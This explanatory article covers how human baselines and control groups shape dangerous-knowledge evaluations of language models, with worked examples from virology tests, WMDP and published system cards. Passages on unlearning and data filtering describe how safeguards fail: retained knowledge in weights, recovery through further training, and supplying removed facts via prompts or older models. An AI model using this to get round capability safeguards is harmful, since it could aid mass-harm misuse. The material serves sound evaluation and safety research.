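# Setting the Baseline in Dangerous-Knowledge Evaluations: Should the Comparison Group Have Current Language Models?

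## Benchmarks, human baselines and control groups

A dangerous-knowledge evaluation tests whether an AI model has knowledge useful for causing mass harm, or can help a person carry out tasks that would contribute to it. Most such tests concern biology, chemistry or cyberattacks. AI companies and government safety institutes run them on new language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) and publish many of the results in documents called model reports or system cards. They usually publish a score, but readers can conclude very little from a score alone.

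Suppose a company reports that its new model answered 40% of the questions on a hard virology test correctly. Whether that is alarming depends on how working virologists do on the same test. The model is far behind them if they score 90%, but ahead of them if they score 20%. It also matters whether the virologists worked from memory, used a search engine, or used last year's language models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, uses a score of 60% to make the same point that readers cannot tell what a score means for real-world risk without something to compare it with.

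How strong a model's score looks can depend heavily on the comparison group. The Virology Capabilities Test asks practical troubleshooting questions about laboratory virology. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with web search scored 5.1% on it, experts without language models 22.2%, and novices with language models 27.7%. A model that scored 40% would have nearly eight times the score of the novices with web search, but less than one and a half times the score of the novices with language models. Each question offers between four and ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects exactly the true ones. Blind guessing succeeds once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten, so 40% on this test is a much better result than 40% on an ordinary four-option quiz.

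### Three test designs

A dangerous-knowledge evaluation has to measure what a particular person or group could do with a model that they could not do before, whereas an ordinary benchmark tests whether the model can do a task. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws this distinction. Evaluators use three designs to study this added ability, but only one measures it directly.

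The cheapest design compares the model only with other models, so it needs no human test-takers. An evaluator puts the same questions to each model, ranks the scores, and can repeat the test whenever a new model appears. McCaslin and colleagues accept this design from developers whose models are not among the most capable, because if a stronger model is already known to fall short of a dangerous level, a weaker one presumably does too. They also warn of "ratcheting", in which a worrying level of competence can start to look normal as the comparison models improve.

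Comparing the model with people takes more work. People take the same test, and their score is the human baseline. McCaslin and colleagues want a report to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the evaluator recruited and paid them, how long they had and what resources they could use. These details matter because people who are rushed, bored or short of tools score below their ability, and a low human score makes the model look more dangerous than it is. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for comparing AI systems with people across mental abilities, is stricter and requires both to work under the same conditions, including the same instructions, answer format and tools. This is a good rule but can be awkward to follow. Zhang and colleagues gave their experts 15 to 30 minutes a question, while their novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

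In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the model and set everyone the same task. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference in results larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and Mathiowetz, 2026) reports such a trial with 153 novices in a physical laboratory, on tasks that together represent a virology workflow. Of the participants with language models, 5.2% completed the workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that chance could easily produce.

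A person using a model can score lower or higher than the model does alone, so the model's own score cannot replace a trial for measuring uplift. On a molecular biology test in the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices using models scored 25.3%, about half the 49.2% that a model scored alone, even though a person with a model can at least copy its answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%.

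For this reason, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) recommends at least three conditions in any such experiment: people with their usual tools, the model alone, and people with the model. The model-alone condition shows whether the person contributed to a good joint result or only passed on what the model produced.

### Control groups and baselines

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of people who run uplift trials, distinguishes control groups from baselines, terms that writers on the subject often use interchangeably. A control group is the comparison group within one study, used to identify the model's effect there. A baseline is a reference point for comparing a result with those from other studies or dates. A human baseline is anchored to what people can currently do or how they currently work.

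The same number can be both a control result and a baseline. The 5.1% that novices scored with web search is a control result within the study by Zhang and colleagues. If a company compares that 5.1% with the score of a model it releases a year later, it is using the figure as a baseline, and has to argue that the participants, the time limits and the state of the web still make the comparison fair.

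The experts' score of 22.2% is a baseline, not a control group result, because expertise was not randomly assigned and the experts had different time limits. Novices with models scored 5.5 percentage points higher, which is striking, but that gap does not measure the models' effect on anyone. Ten people without science backgrounds answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without models from one task to the next. This design cancels out differences in ability between participants, but ten people is a small sample for any claim about novices in general.

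A control group always has other tools, even without the technology being tested. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed gave the example of studies of Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers. Programmers already had autocomplete and other software that finished their lines for them, so a trial of Copilot measures its advantage over whichever of those tools the control group kept. The interviewees said that control groups' resources vary widely, from basic web search in some trials to human experts or specialised software in others.

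### The ladder of conditions

Four conditions cover most of the comparisons in this field. Each adds something to the one above it.

| Condition | What participants may use |
|---|---|
| No tools | Their own knowledge |
| Web search | Search engines, papers and manuals, but no language models |
| Existing models | Web search and the language models already available |
| New model | Everything above, and the model under test |

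Comparing neighbouring rows isolates the effect of one addition, but many trials skip a row by comparing people who have a model with people who have only the web. Their results therefore combine the effects of two additions, including whatever older models would have contributed anyway.

The web-search condition is the usual choice for control groups in biology. Zhang and colleagues and Hong and colleagues both used it, and the sample wording that McCaslin and colleagues offer as good reporting practice describes experts with unrestricted internet access "excluding AI assistance tools". *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build working AI agents, is an example of the existing-models condition from outside the dangerous domains. For its human baseline, two people attempted each task with a soft limit of four hours and could use Claude Code, a programming assistant,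 running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. The automated system also ran on Opus 4.8, so the comparison shows roughly what a person adds to the model. On most tasks, the stronger of the two people outscored the automated system.

The models covered by the existing-models row also change over time. The novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues used systems such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which were among the strongest available in mid-2025. The 27.7% figure therefore showed what people could do with the newest models at the time. For a developer testing a model in late 2026, it is an old measurement of what people can do with models that have long been on the market, and it is probably too low.

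### Uplift

Uplift is the gain in people's performance from access to a model. As a formula:

U = S(people with the new model) − S(control group)

Here S is the mean score of a group on the task, and U is undefined without a specified control group. On the virology test, mid-2025 models gave novices an uplift of 27.7 − 5.1 = 22.6 percentage points over web search. U can also be negative. In the laboratory trial it was 5.2 − 6.6 = −1.4 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero given the trial's size. Paskov and colleagues call "uplift" a misnomer because some of these studies find no gain.

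An invented case shows what the choice of control does. Say that a developer tests a new model on the same virology questions, and that novices who have it score 35%. Say too that the earlier figures still hold. Then:

- over web search, U = 35 − 5.1 = 29.9 points;
- over existing models, U = 35 − 27.7 = 7.3 points.

Both figures are correct, and the 22.6-point difference between them is the gain that existing models had already given over web search. In general, uplift over web search equals uplift over existing models plus the uplift that existing models provide over web search, as long as the participants and tasks stay the same. If a developer publishes only one of the two figures, readers cannot work out the other without results from a group that had the existing models.

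Some researchers divide the scores instead of subtracting them. Vaccaro and colleagues define uplift as the performance of people with the model divided by the performance of people alone, so 1 means no effect and 5 means a fivefold gain. Because a ratio has no units, it allows comparison between tasks scored in different ways. If people alone score zero, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues propose treating as a sign that the model has made something newly possible. The ratio is unstable when the control group scores close to zero, because one or two lucky answers can double or halve it.

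The absolute gain and the ratio can rank the same results differently. On the virology test, novices went from 5.1% to 27.7%, a gain of 22.6 points and a ratio of 5.4. On a companion test about human pathogens, they went from 10.4% to 41.3%, a larger gain of 30.9 points but a smaller ratio of 4.0. Published figures sometimes use a third measure, the odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer with the odds of one in the control group. The headline result from Zhang and colleagues, that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio. The novices' adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, a gain of about 12 points and a ratio of between three and four.

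### Marginal and absolute risk

A test score does not measure risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses an international safety standard that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. A large uplift on a written test may change neither by much if the real obstacle is something the test does not cover. CSIS notes, for example, that a model that explains uranium enrichment does not supply centrifuges or fissile material. But even a small uplift could matter a great deal to someone who lacks only one step.

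Absolute risk is the total risk, whatever its source. Marginal risk is the part that a model adds over a stated baseline:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk in the baseline situation

The term came into wide use in AI policy through the debate on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. An early policy brief, summarised in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), urged people to judge such models against closed models or pre-existing technologies. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this advice into a six-step procedure. The analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the defences already in place. The analyst then presents evidence of the risk that open models add, estimates how hard that added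 risk would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

Their motivating case came from biology. Open models can produce accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but much of that information is also on the public internet, and researchers who leave out the second fact will reach a very different conclusion from those who include it. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and judged six of the studies incomplete, but said this did not make them wrong.

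They also let analysts choose the baseline, which could be the world as it stands or a hypothetical one in which the developer had released the same model only through a controlled service. Developers have since found more options. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a research institute's analysis of company policies, lists human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, and the company's own previous model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* divides baselines into two kinds. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems, for instance by allowing only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline, or current-model baseline, includes the most risk-enabling models already available, so it changes each time somebody releases a stronger one.

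GovAI considers the focus on marginal risk sensible in general, and marginal risk is usually easier to measure than absolute risk, but there is disagreement about how much it should determine decisions. Marginal risk also depends on the baseline. The model that scored 40% might add a good deal of risk if the comparison group has web search, but almost none if the group already has comparable models. The absolute risk after its release is the same in both cases.

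## What a low score means against each baseline

Take an invented test of 100 questions on laboratory biology, each worth one point. Experts with web search average 22. Experts who can also use the language models already on the market average 45. A developer gives the test to its new model alone, and the model scores 40.

The model is above expert level compared with experts who lack language models, scoring nearly twice as high, but low compared with experts who have current ones, scoring five points below them. Both verdicts are correct. The first is about how much the model can do, and the second is about how much it might add to the tools people already have. A reader who sees only one may well take it as an answer to both questions.

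The second comparison is also indirect, because the 45 was scored by experts working with models, while the 40 was scored by a model working alone. The best existing model might score 30 by itself, with the experts' own knowledge supplying the rest. The new model would then beat the best existing model by ten points and still fall below the current-model baseline. To measure what it adds, the developer would have to give it to experts like those who scored 45 and see whether they did better.

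### The three zones

The two baselines divide the scale into three zones, below 22, from 22 to 45, and above 45.

A score of 15% is below both baselines and supports the claim that the model, on its own, answers fewer of these questions than experts with a search engine. That is reassuring about experts, but the model could still help novices. Novices with web search scored only 5.1% on the real Virology Capabilities Test, so a novice could roughly triple that score by copying the answers of a model that scored 15%.

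The invented model's score of 40 falls between the baselines. Before language models existed, a tool that outscored experts with web search would have been a large change, and this result still supports a claim of substantial ability. It also shows that experts who gave up their existing tools and copied the new model's answers would do slightly worse. It does not show that the model is harmless, because the existing tools may be dangerous too. Each model in a series could pass this comparison while the total risk kept growing, as *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns.

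If the model scored 55, it would beat experts using everything already available. That would be good evidence that it can answer questions existing tools do not readily answer, and a strong reason to run an uplift trial. It would not yet be evidence that people would do better with the model, because people can score well below the model they are using. Success on separate questions also does not show that a model can combine the answers into a working plan.

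### Models that know different things

A score below the current-model baseline does not even prove that the new model adds nothing. The 40 questions it answers correctly need not be among the 45 that experts with existing models answer correctly. Suppose the results overlap like this:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts with existing models right | 28 | 17 | 45 |
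| Experts with existing models wrong | 12 | 43 | 55 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The new model solves 12 questions that the experts miss with existing tools. An expert with both could therefore reach 45 + 12 = 57.

That figure depends on the expert recognising the right answer when the two sources disagree. On 29 questions (17 + 12), exactly one source is right. An expert who always picks correctly gets 57, but one who guesses between them gets 28 + 14.5 = 42.5 on average, which is worse than ignoring the new model. To gain anything, the expert has to choose correctly on more than 17 of the 29, or about 59%. This is easier for a programmer, who can often run the code to see whether it works, than for a biologist, who may need weeks of laboratory work to find out that advice was bad.

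A developer can't work out the overlap from the two totals alone. The best possible combined score would be 45 if the experts had also answered all 40 of the model's questions correctly, and 85 if there were no overlap. The developer can narrow this range only by comparing the results question by question, which requires the baseline group to have taken the same test. A weaker model that scored 15, with 12 of those correct answers on questions the experts missed, would also raise the best possible combined score to 57.

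### Errors in the baseline, ceilings and floors

Any mistake in the baseline carries over to the result with the opposite sign. If the measured baseline is e points too high, then

measured gain = true gain − e

A baseline set too low gives false alarms. If the web-search experts were rushed and scored 12 instead of 22, a model that scored 18 would look better than the experts when it is worse. A baseline set too high gives false reassurance. Suppose the group with current models scored 45 using specialist software that few attackers could get, and would have scored 35 without it. The new model's score of 40 should then put it above both baselines, but the developer would report it as below what people can already do.

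A false alarm can lead to more testing, a delayed release, or restrictions on legitimate users, while false reassurance can lead to the release of a dangerous model. If that model's weights are open, the developer cannot recall the copies.

Even an accurate baseline is of little use if the test is too easy or too hard. If experts with existing models already score 96 out of 100, a new model can raise their score by at most four points, however capable it is. This is a ceiling effect, which harder questions can fix. A floor effect occurs when a task is so hard that nearly everyone fails with or without help. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, both groups scored close to the floor.

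Floor effects also complicate tests of safeguards, because a low score isn't evidence that a safeguard works if the model would have scored low without it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from models' training data, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. They first tried medical exams on their smaller models, but even the models trained on all the data did too badly to show whether removing the text had made a difference.

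### Near-chance scores on WMDP

The standard test for safeguards of this kind is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). It contains several thousand multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, chosen to be close to dangerous knowledge without containing it. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. If a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 40% corresponds to knowing 20% of the answers.

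Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argue that a model that scores low probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use, while one that scores high is not necessarily unsafe. The second claim is sound, but whether the first holds depends on why the model scored low.

They tested it on models that had gone through unlearning, which is further training meant to remove knowledge. Their method lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions, but only from 58.5% to 57.0% on a general knowledge test. By the guessing formula, the model went from knowing 54% of the biology answers to knowing about 6%. It did about as badly on 122 more sensitive questions that the team had kept out of the public test, so the effect was not limited to the published questions.

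A model can score low while its weights, the numbers in which it stores what it has learned, still hold the knowledge. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports a fall from 43.10% to 26.47% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions using a method that interferes with the model's internal processing while it answers and leaves the weights unchanged. For unlearning that does alter the weights, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, found that models scoring near 30% on the biology questions still held most of the knowledge.

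Chance is also not quite the right floor for this test, because always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance*. A test-taker who knew no biology but had noticed this pattern would easily beat the unlearned Zephyr. A score as low as 29.3% may therefore show that unlearning disrupted the model's ability to answer, whether or not it also removed what the model knew. To avoid this problem, O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a second version of the test in which the model never sees the options side by side.

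### Filtered training data

O'Brien and colleagues studied data filtering, in which the developer removes text on a dangerous subject before training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the data and others without the biology documents their filters flagged. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set. They made sure that the unfiltered model reached 50% on the biology questions, so that a drop would be measurable. The filtered models scored at chance on the version of the questions that didn't show the answer options side by side, with no apparent loss of unrelated abilities.

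A near-chance score from a filtered model is better evidence about its weights, because the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much further training on the missing subject as models with safeguards added after training. For the same reason, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) rank unlearning after training as the weakest approach in *DETER* and filtering as stronger. With their own method, which also suppresses the knowledge during training, a model with a billion parameters needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone.

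Filtering also has more effect on larger models, at least at the sizes tested so far. After the strictest filtering, Rathi and Radford's largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found the same trend in models trained on protein sequences. But most of the loss on viral proteins came from a single family of viruses, and some families showed almost none, so a low average can hide areas where the model is about as good as before. Someone with the missing data could also undo the safeguard, since a modest amount of further training on that data restored nearly all the lost performance.

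The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes filtering as more effective against broad areas of knowledge than against narrow behaviours, and lists cost and errors among the difficulties of filtering. A model may also infer some of the removed material from the harmless text that remains, though *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats this as unresolved.

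### When the user has search or another model

Even if the knowledge is absent from a model's weights, a user can supply it in the prompt. *UnUnlearning* (2024) argues that this applies both to knowledge a developer has removed and to knowledge the model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested the idea with 1,000 questions written from the abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models did well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. A near-chance score on WMDP is therefore a closed-book result, and most people who use a model can also use a search engine.

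Whether this matters depends on the baseline. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool without the model, so the model probably adds little. This argument assumes a web-search baseline and is reasonable for simple facts. Their questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the test shows that the models can find an answer on a page, but not how much they would help someone understand a difficult paper or combine several. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that very capable models could learn a filtered subject from a few examples supplied by a search tool, but the models in these two studies are too small to settle this.

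Against a current-model baseline, a low score can miss what a new model adds to existing ones. Suppose a new model reasons very well but has had its dangerous biology knowledge filtered out, and scores 26% on WMDP. A user could get the missing facts from an older, unfiltered model and ask the new one to plan the work or find out why a step failed. The models are again complementary, because the new one reasons better than the older one, but a test of recalled facts barely measures that. Only a trial in which people have access to both models would show how much the new one helps them.

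The score also applies only to the version the developer tested. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a way to produce versions with and without a given capability from a single training run. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could offer a filtered version to the public and a full one to trusted users. A reader could then learn nothing about the full version from a near-chance score on the filtered one. Model cards, the documents developers publish with their models, often do not state how much data was filtered out, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. A reader who finds a score of 26% in a model card may therefore not be able to tell whether the model never learned the subject or has only stopped answering questions about it.

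## Who should be in the comparison group

Who belongs in the comparison group depends on who might misuse the model. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model reaches the High level of concern in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It can reach the Critical level by helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. An uplift trial for the High level therefore needs participants with little training, while a trial for the Critical level needs specialists.

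Yet the tests OpenAI uses for the High level compare the model with people who have doctorates. This makes sense because the model takes these tests alone. The experts represent the adviser a novice attacker would otherwise need, whereas the participants in an uplift trial represent the attacker. OpenAI suspects that a main obstacle for novices is a lack of practical laboratory skill, including tacit knowledge, which people pick up from experience and colleagues and rarely write down. A model that solves laboratory problems as well as a trained scientist might supply some of what novices lack.

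A novice baseline can also help rule out danger on such a test. In a sample passage that McCaslin and colleagues offer to developers, science undergraduates score 60% on a fairly easy multiple-choice test. A model that scores below them almost certainly lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability, while a higher score is only weak evidence of danger and calls for more testing.

### Novices, specialists and people in between

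The main argument for testing novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose a country has 300 million people, including 200,000 specialists in biology, and that one person in a million in either group wants to cause mass harm. That makes about 300 dangerous novices and 0.2 dangerous specialists. A model that raised each dangerous specialist's chance of success by 15 percentage points would add 0.03 expected attacks (0.2 × 0.15). Raising each dangerous novice's chance by 0.01 points would add the same number (300 × 0.0001). No feasible trial could detect a gain that small, so a trial that finds no effect on novices cannot fully rule out this risk.

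AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* similarly argues, without the arithmetic, that high barriers to entry have limited how many people have dangerous skills, and that widely available models could turn amateurs into capable attackers.

The argument for testing specialists is that they start much closer to a dangerous ability. They know what to ask and can often spot a bad answer, so they will probably benefit from a better model before novices do. A developer that waits for novices to succeed may notice the danger late. Some past attackers were also well trained. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect behind the 1995 Tokyo subway attack, had people with graduate degrees in its biological weapons programme, and the FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence researcher had sent the anthrax letters of 2001. A specialist who succeeds might also do far more damage than a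 novice, a difference the calculation above leaves out. But some specialists can already do the dangerous work, so a model adds little for them.

People with some training, such as a biology degree, may be the most worrying group, because they can follow technical advice but still get stuck at particular steps. They also matter for interpreting troubleshooting tests. One objection to these tests is that a novice would not know enough to ask the questions. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* partly accepts this but argues that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a person to the point where they need expert help.

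Specialists are harder to study than novices because a recent graduate and a professor with 20 years in the laboratory may both count as experts. The alternating design that Zhang and colleagues used with novices would reduce this problem.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test has the best-known expert baseline in the field. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, developed it with the Center for AI Safety. Sixty-eight virologists drew on their own laboratory work to write more than 500 questions. Each had at least a year of graduate research experience, and the average was almost six years. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio then removed questions that non-experts could answer with a web search. That left 322, of which 221 include an image.

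The last filter lowers any baseline that uses novices with web search, because it removed the questions that similar people could answer. The 5.1% that Zhang and colleagues measured therefore partly reflects how the test was made. On virology questions not filtered this way, language models would probably show a smaller gain over web search.

For the human baseline, 36 virologists with internet access answered questions matched to their declared specialties and averaged 22.1%. Zhang and colleagues give an almost identical expert score for the test, 22.2%, and describe it as a score without language models. SecureBio later asked some of its participants whether they used language models in their work, and all of them said no, so a ban would have made little difference to some of these virologists.

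Matching questions to each expert's specialty favours the humans, since a virologist would presumably do worse on the full test. This is fair if the aim is to test whether a model can replace a specialist in their own field. But it gives the model no credit for breadth, which could matter to an attacker who needs advice on several methods and knows no virologists.

OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% on the whole test. SecureBio also compared it with the virologists on the questions they had answered, and o3 outscored 94% of them, or 34 of the 36. In a group that small, each person changes the percentile by almost three points.

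OpenAI uses the same data in a simpler way. The expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%, which OpenAI rounds to 31% and uses as an estimate of the 80th percentile. It then compares a model's score on all 322 questions with that figure. The two methods can give different results. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% on the whole test, which is above OpenAI's threshold, but SecureBio placed it at only the 75th percentile of the experts. This is probably because the experts' question sets varied in difficulty, so a score on the whole test doesn't show how a model would do on a given expert's set.

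The low expert scores are surprising because other virologists wrote and checked the answers. Each answer is one that several experts agreed on, and SecureBio suggests that individuals are worse at finding this consensus than expected, while models trained on text from the whole field are good at it. SecureBio also noticed a few questions on which models consistently gave a different answer from the official one. If some of those official answers are wrong, the scores understate how well models and dissenting experts do.

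Current models score far above the average expert on the test. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 55.8% in OpenAI's run, about two and a half times the experts' mean. SecureBio measured 57.8% for the same model, the highest score it had seen on the test. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes in its successor, which OpenAI released in November, but no distinct jump in biological ability.

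Scores from different testers are hard to compare, partly because the testers treat refusals differently. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to get an upper bound, which raises Astra's score to 63.1%. SecureBio leaves out the questions a model refuses. If OpenAI did the same, Astra's score would be about 60.2% (55.8 divided by the 92.7% of questions that Astra did not refuse).

Using teams of experts as the comparison group also changes the result. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported in May 2026 that the latest models scored 55% to 61%, which it described as on a par with teams of top virologists. The same models can therefore score far higher than an individual expert but about the same as a good team.

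### Turning several people into one score

A developer has to reduce a group's results to a single number before it can say whether a model is above or below the human baseline. Suppose five experts take a 100-question test and score 10, 15, 20, 30 and 50. The most common answer among them is right on 40 questions, and at least one of them is right on 70. A new model scores 28.

| Way of combining the experts | Baseline | The model is |
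|---|---|---|
| Median | 20 | above |
| Mean | 25 | above |
| 80th percentile | 30 | below |
| Most common answer to each question | 40 | below |
| Best expert | 50 | below |
| At least one expert right | 70 | below |

Whether a model outperforms the experts can even depend on whether the comparison uses their mean or their median. A model that scored 22 would beat three of the five experts but still be below their mean, because one very good expert pulls the mean up.

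The choice should depend on the threat. The median score is a reasonable estimate for a specialist whom an attacker might persuade to help. A consensus score suits an organised team, because groups can be much more accurate than their members. If five people each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 84% of the time. But a group can also be less accurate than its members. If each person has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right 32% of the time.

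Counting a question as solved when any one expert, or any one of a model's attempts, gets it right makes sense only if somebody can tell which answer works. OpenAI reports that in government tests, GPT-5.5, an earlier model, solved 66.7% of expert-level cyber tasks on a single attempt and 90.5% when one success in five attempts was enough. An attacker who can check each attempt may well get the higher rate. It would be unfair to compare that rate with the results of people who had only one attempt each.

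Falling short of a demanding baseline is weak evidence that a model is safe. A model that scored 28% on the virology test would do much better than the average expert but still miss OpenAI's 31% threshold.

### Expert baselines in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI used four tests, including the virology test, to decide whether GPT-6 Astra had reached the High level in biology. The second test uses 108 ProtocolQA questions, in short-answer form, about how to fix errors introduced into published laboratory procedures. The third, TroubleshootingBench, has 156 questions about 52 procedures that scientists have used themselves and that are not available online. The fourth is a set of 60 unpublished multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge.

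| Test | People behind the baseline | Threshold | Astra's score | With refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 36 virologists | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA | 19 scientists with PhDs | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | Experts, number not given | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 12 scientists with PhDs | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

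OpenAI counted three of the four as above their thresholds and treated the model as High. It describes three of the thresholds as the 80th percentile of experts. The 80% for tacit knowledge is a consensus score, which takes the most common expert response to each question as the group's answer.

In the 2024 system card for its o1 model, OpenAI gave two expert baselines for a multiple-choice test, a consensus score of 80% and a median score of 57%. Every model it tested beat the median but none beat the consensus, so whether the models appeared to outperform experts depended on which baseline readers saw.

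Small differences can also decide whether a model exceeds the baseline. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.67% on the tacit knowledge test, just above the 80% baseline. With 60 questions, that is a difference of one correct answer, 49 rather than 48. Astra's result depends on how one scores refusals. It scored 63.3%, or 38 correct answers. Its adjusted score, which counts refusals as correct, is 90%, or 54 answers, so it refused 16 questions. Excluding those gives 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is still above the baseline.

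OpenAI has changed the labels on some baselines without changing the numbers. It called the virology baseline of 22.1% a median for GPT-5.5 and a mean for Astra. It called the ProtocolQA baseline of 54% a consensus for GPT-5.5 and an 80th percentile for Astra. SecureBio's account of the virology test supports "mean". The ProtocolQA label matters more, because that is the one test on which Astra scored below the baseline, and OpenAI gives no median or mean for it. A reader of the Astra card therefore cannot tell whether Astra's 41.4% is better or worse than a typical PhD scientist's score.

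Twelve people are also very few for estimating an 80th percentile, because the result depends mainly on the best three or four. Even if OpenAI had drawn its 12 experts at random, there would be a 7% chance (0.8 to the power of 12) that none came from the top fifth of their profession. The threshold would then probably be too easy for a model to pass.

### What a developer should report

The STREAM standard has three items on human baselines, each with a minimum requirement and a stricter one for full credit. McCaslin and colleagues want the information required by these items in the model report itself, even if another organisation ran the baseline and published the details elsewhere.

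At minimum, a developer must report the number of people and their qualifications, a suitable summary of their scores, the time allowed and the resources available. For full credit, it must also describe how people were recruited and anything likely to bias recruitment, such as drawing every expert from one research group. It must give the uncertainty in the scores, explain why it summarised them that way, and describe any important differences between the people's test and the model's, for instance if people answered only questions in their own field. It must also report the incentives and the time people actually spent on a typical question.

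Much of this draws on Wei and colleagues (2025), who reviewed human baselines in AI evaluation and proposed a checklist for them. McCaslin and colleagues cite that review's complaints that samples are often too small and that reports call models "above human average" without saying which humans they mean. They also cite its recommendations that evaluators calculate in advance how many people they need, offer incentives that encourage real effort, and often set time limits and other conditions close to those a real attacker would face. A test shortened to save money on human participants may no longer be comparable with the one the model took.

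In the standard's sample wording, fifteen hypothetical experts average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. Because the interval is so wide, evaluators could not confidently say that a model scoring 55% is worse than such experts, or that one scoring 70% is better.

The Astra system card leaves out some of these items. OpenAI gives the number of people for the virology test, ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, and describes the ProtocolQA group as PhD scientists with over a year of laboratory experience. But its descriptions of these baselines omit recruitment, time limits, permitted tools, pay and the uncertainty in the human scores. They also don't mention that the virologists answered only questions in their declared specialties, while the model answered all 322. Without knowing the permitted tools, readers can't tell whether these are web-search baselines.

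Under the standard, a developer may omit a human baseline if it explains why and offers another comparison. One acceptable reason is that weaker models already score far above experts, which is now nearly true of the virology test. Another is that testing people would be illegal, unsafe or too expensive. McCaslin and colleagues suggest then asking experts what score would worry them. OpenAI has begun to do this at the Critical level, using internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts to inform the thresholds for three new tests of biological prediction. It says that setting these thresholds is difficult and that the results are preliminary. The thresholds reflect the scores experts would find worrying, which may be quite different from the scores those experts would get on the tests.

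## Keeping language models out of a control group

Control groups in biology trials may usually search the web but not use language models. Researchers could once enforce this rule by not giving participants a model. Today participants can open a chatbot on their phones in seconds. Even those who obey the rule can end up reading a model's advice, because a search engine may put an AI-written answer above its results and some of the pages it lists contain text that a model wrote.

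To exclude the influence of AI, some researchers define the control condition as "2023 level online resources", a phrase from Anthropic. By 2025 parts of the web already looked fairly different from 2023, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest, in an appendix on uplift trials, keeping control participants off certain search engines and websites. Language models were already on the web in 2023, since OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022.

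Limiting a control group to 2023-level resources is also different from giving it no language models. If researchers block chatbots and AI summaries today, control participants can still read papers and watch videos published since 2023. If researchers hide that material too, they come closer to the conditions of 2023, but the control group has less information than anyone with a web browser now.

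### What people who run these trials say

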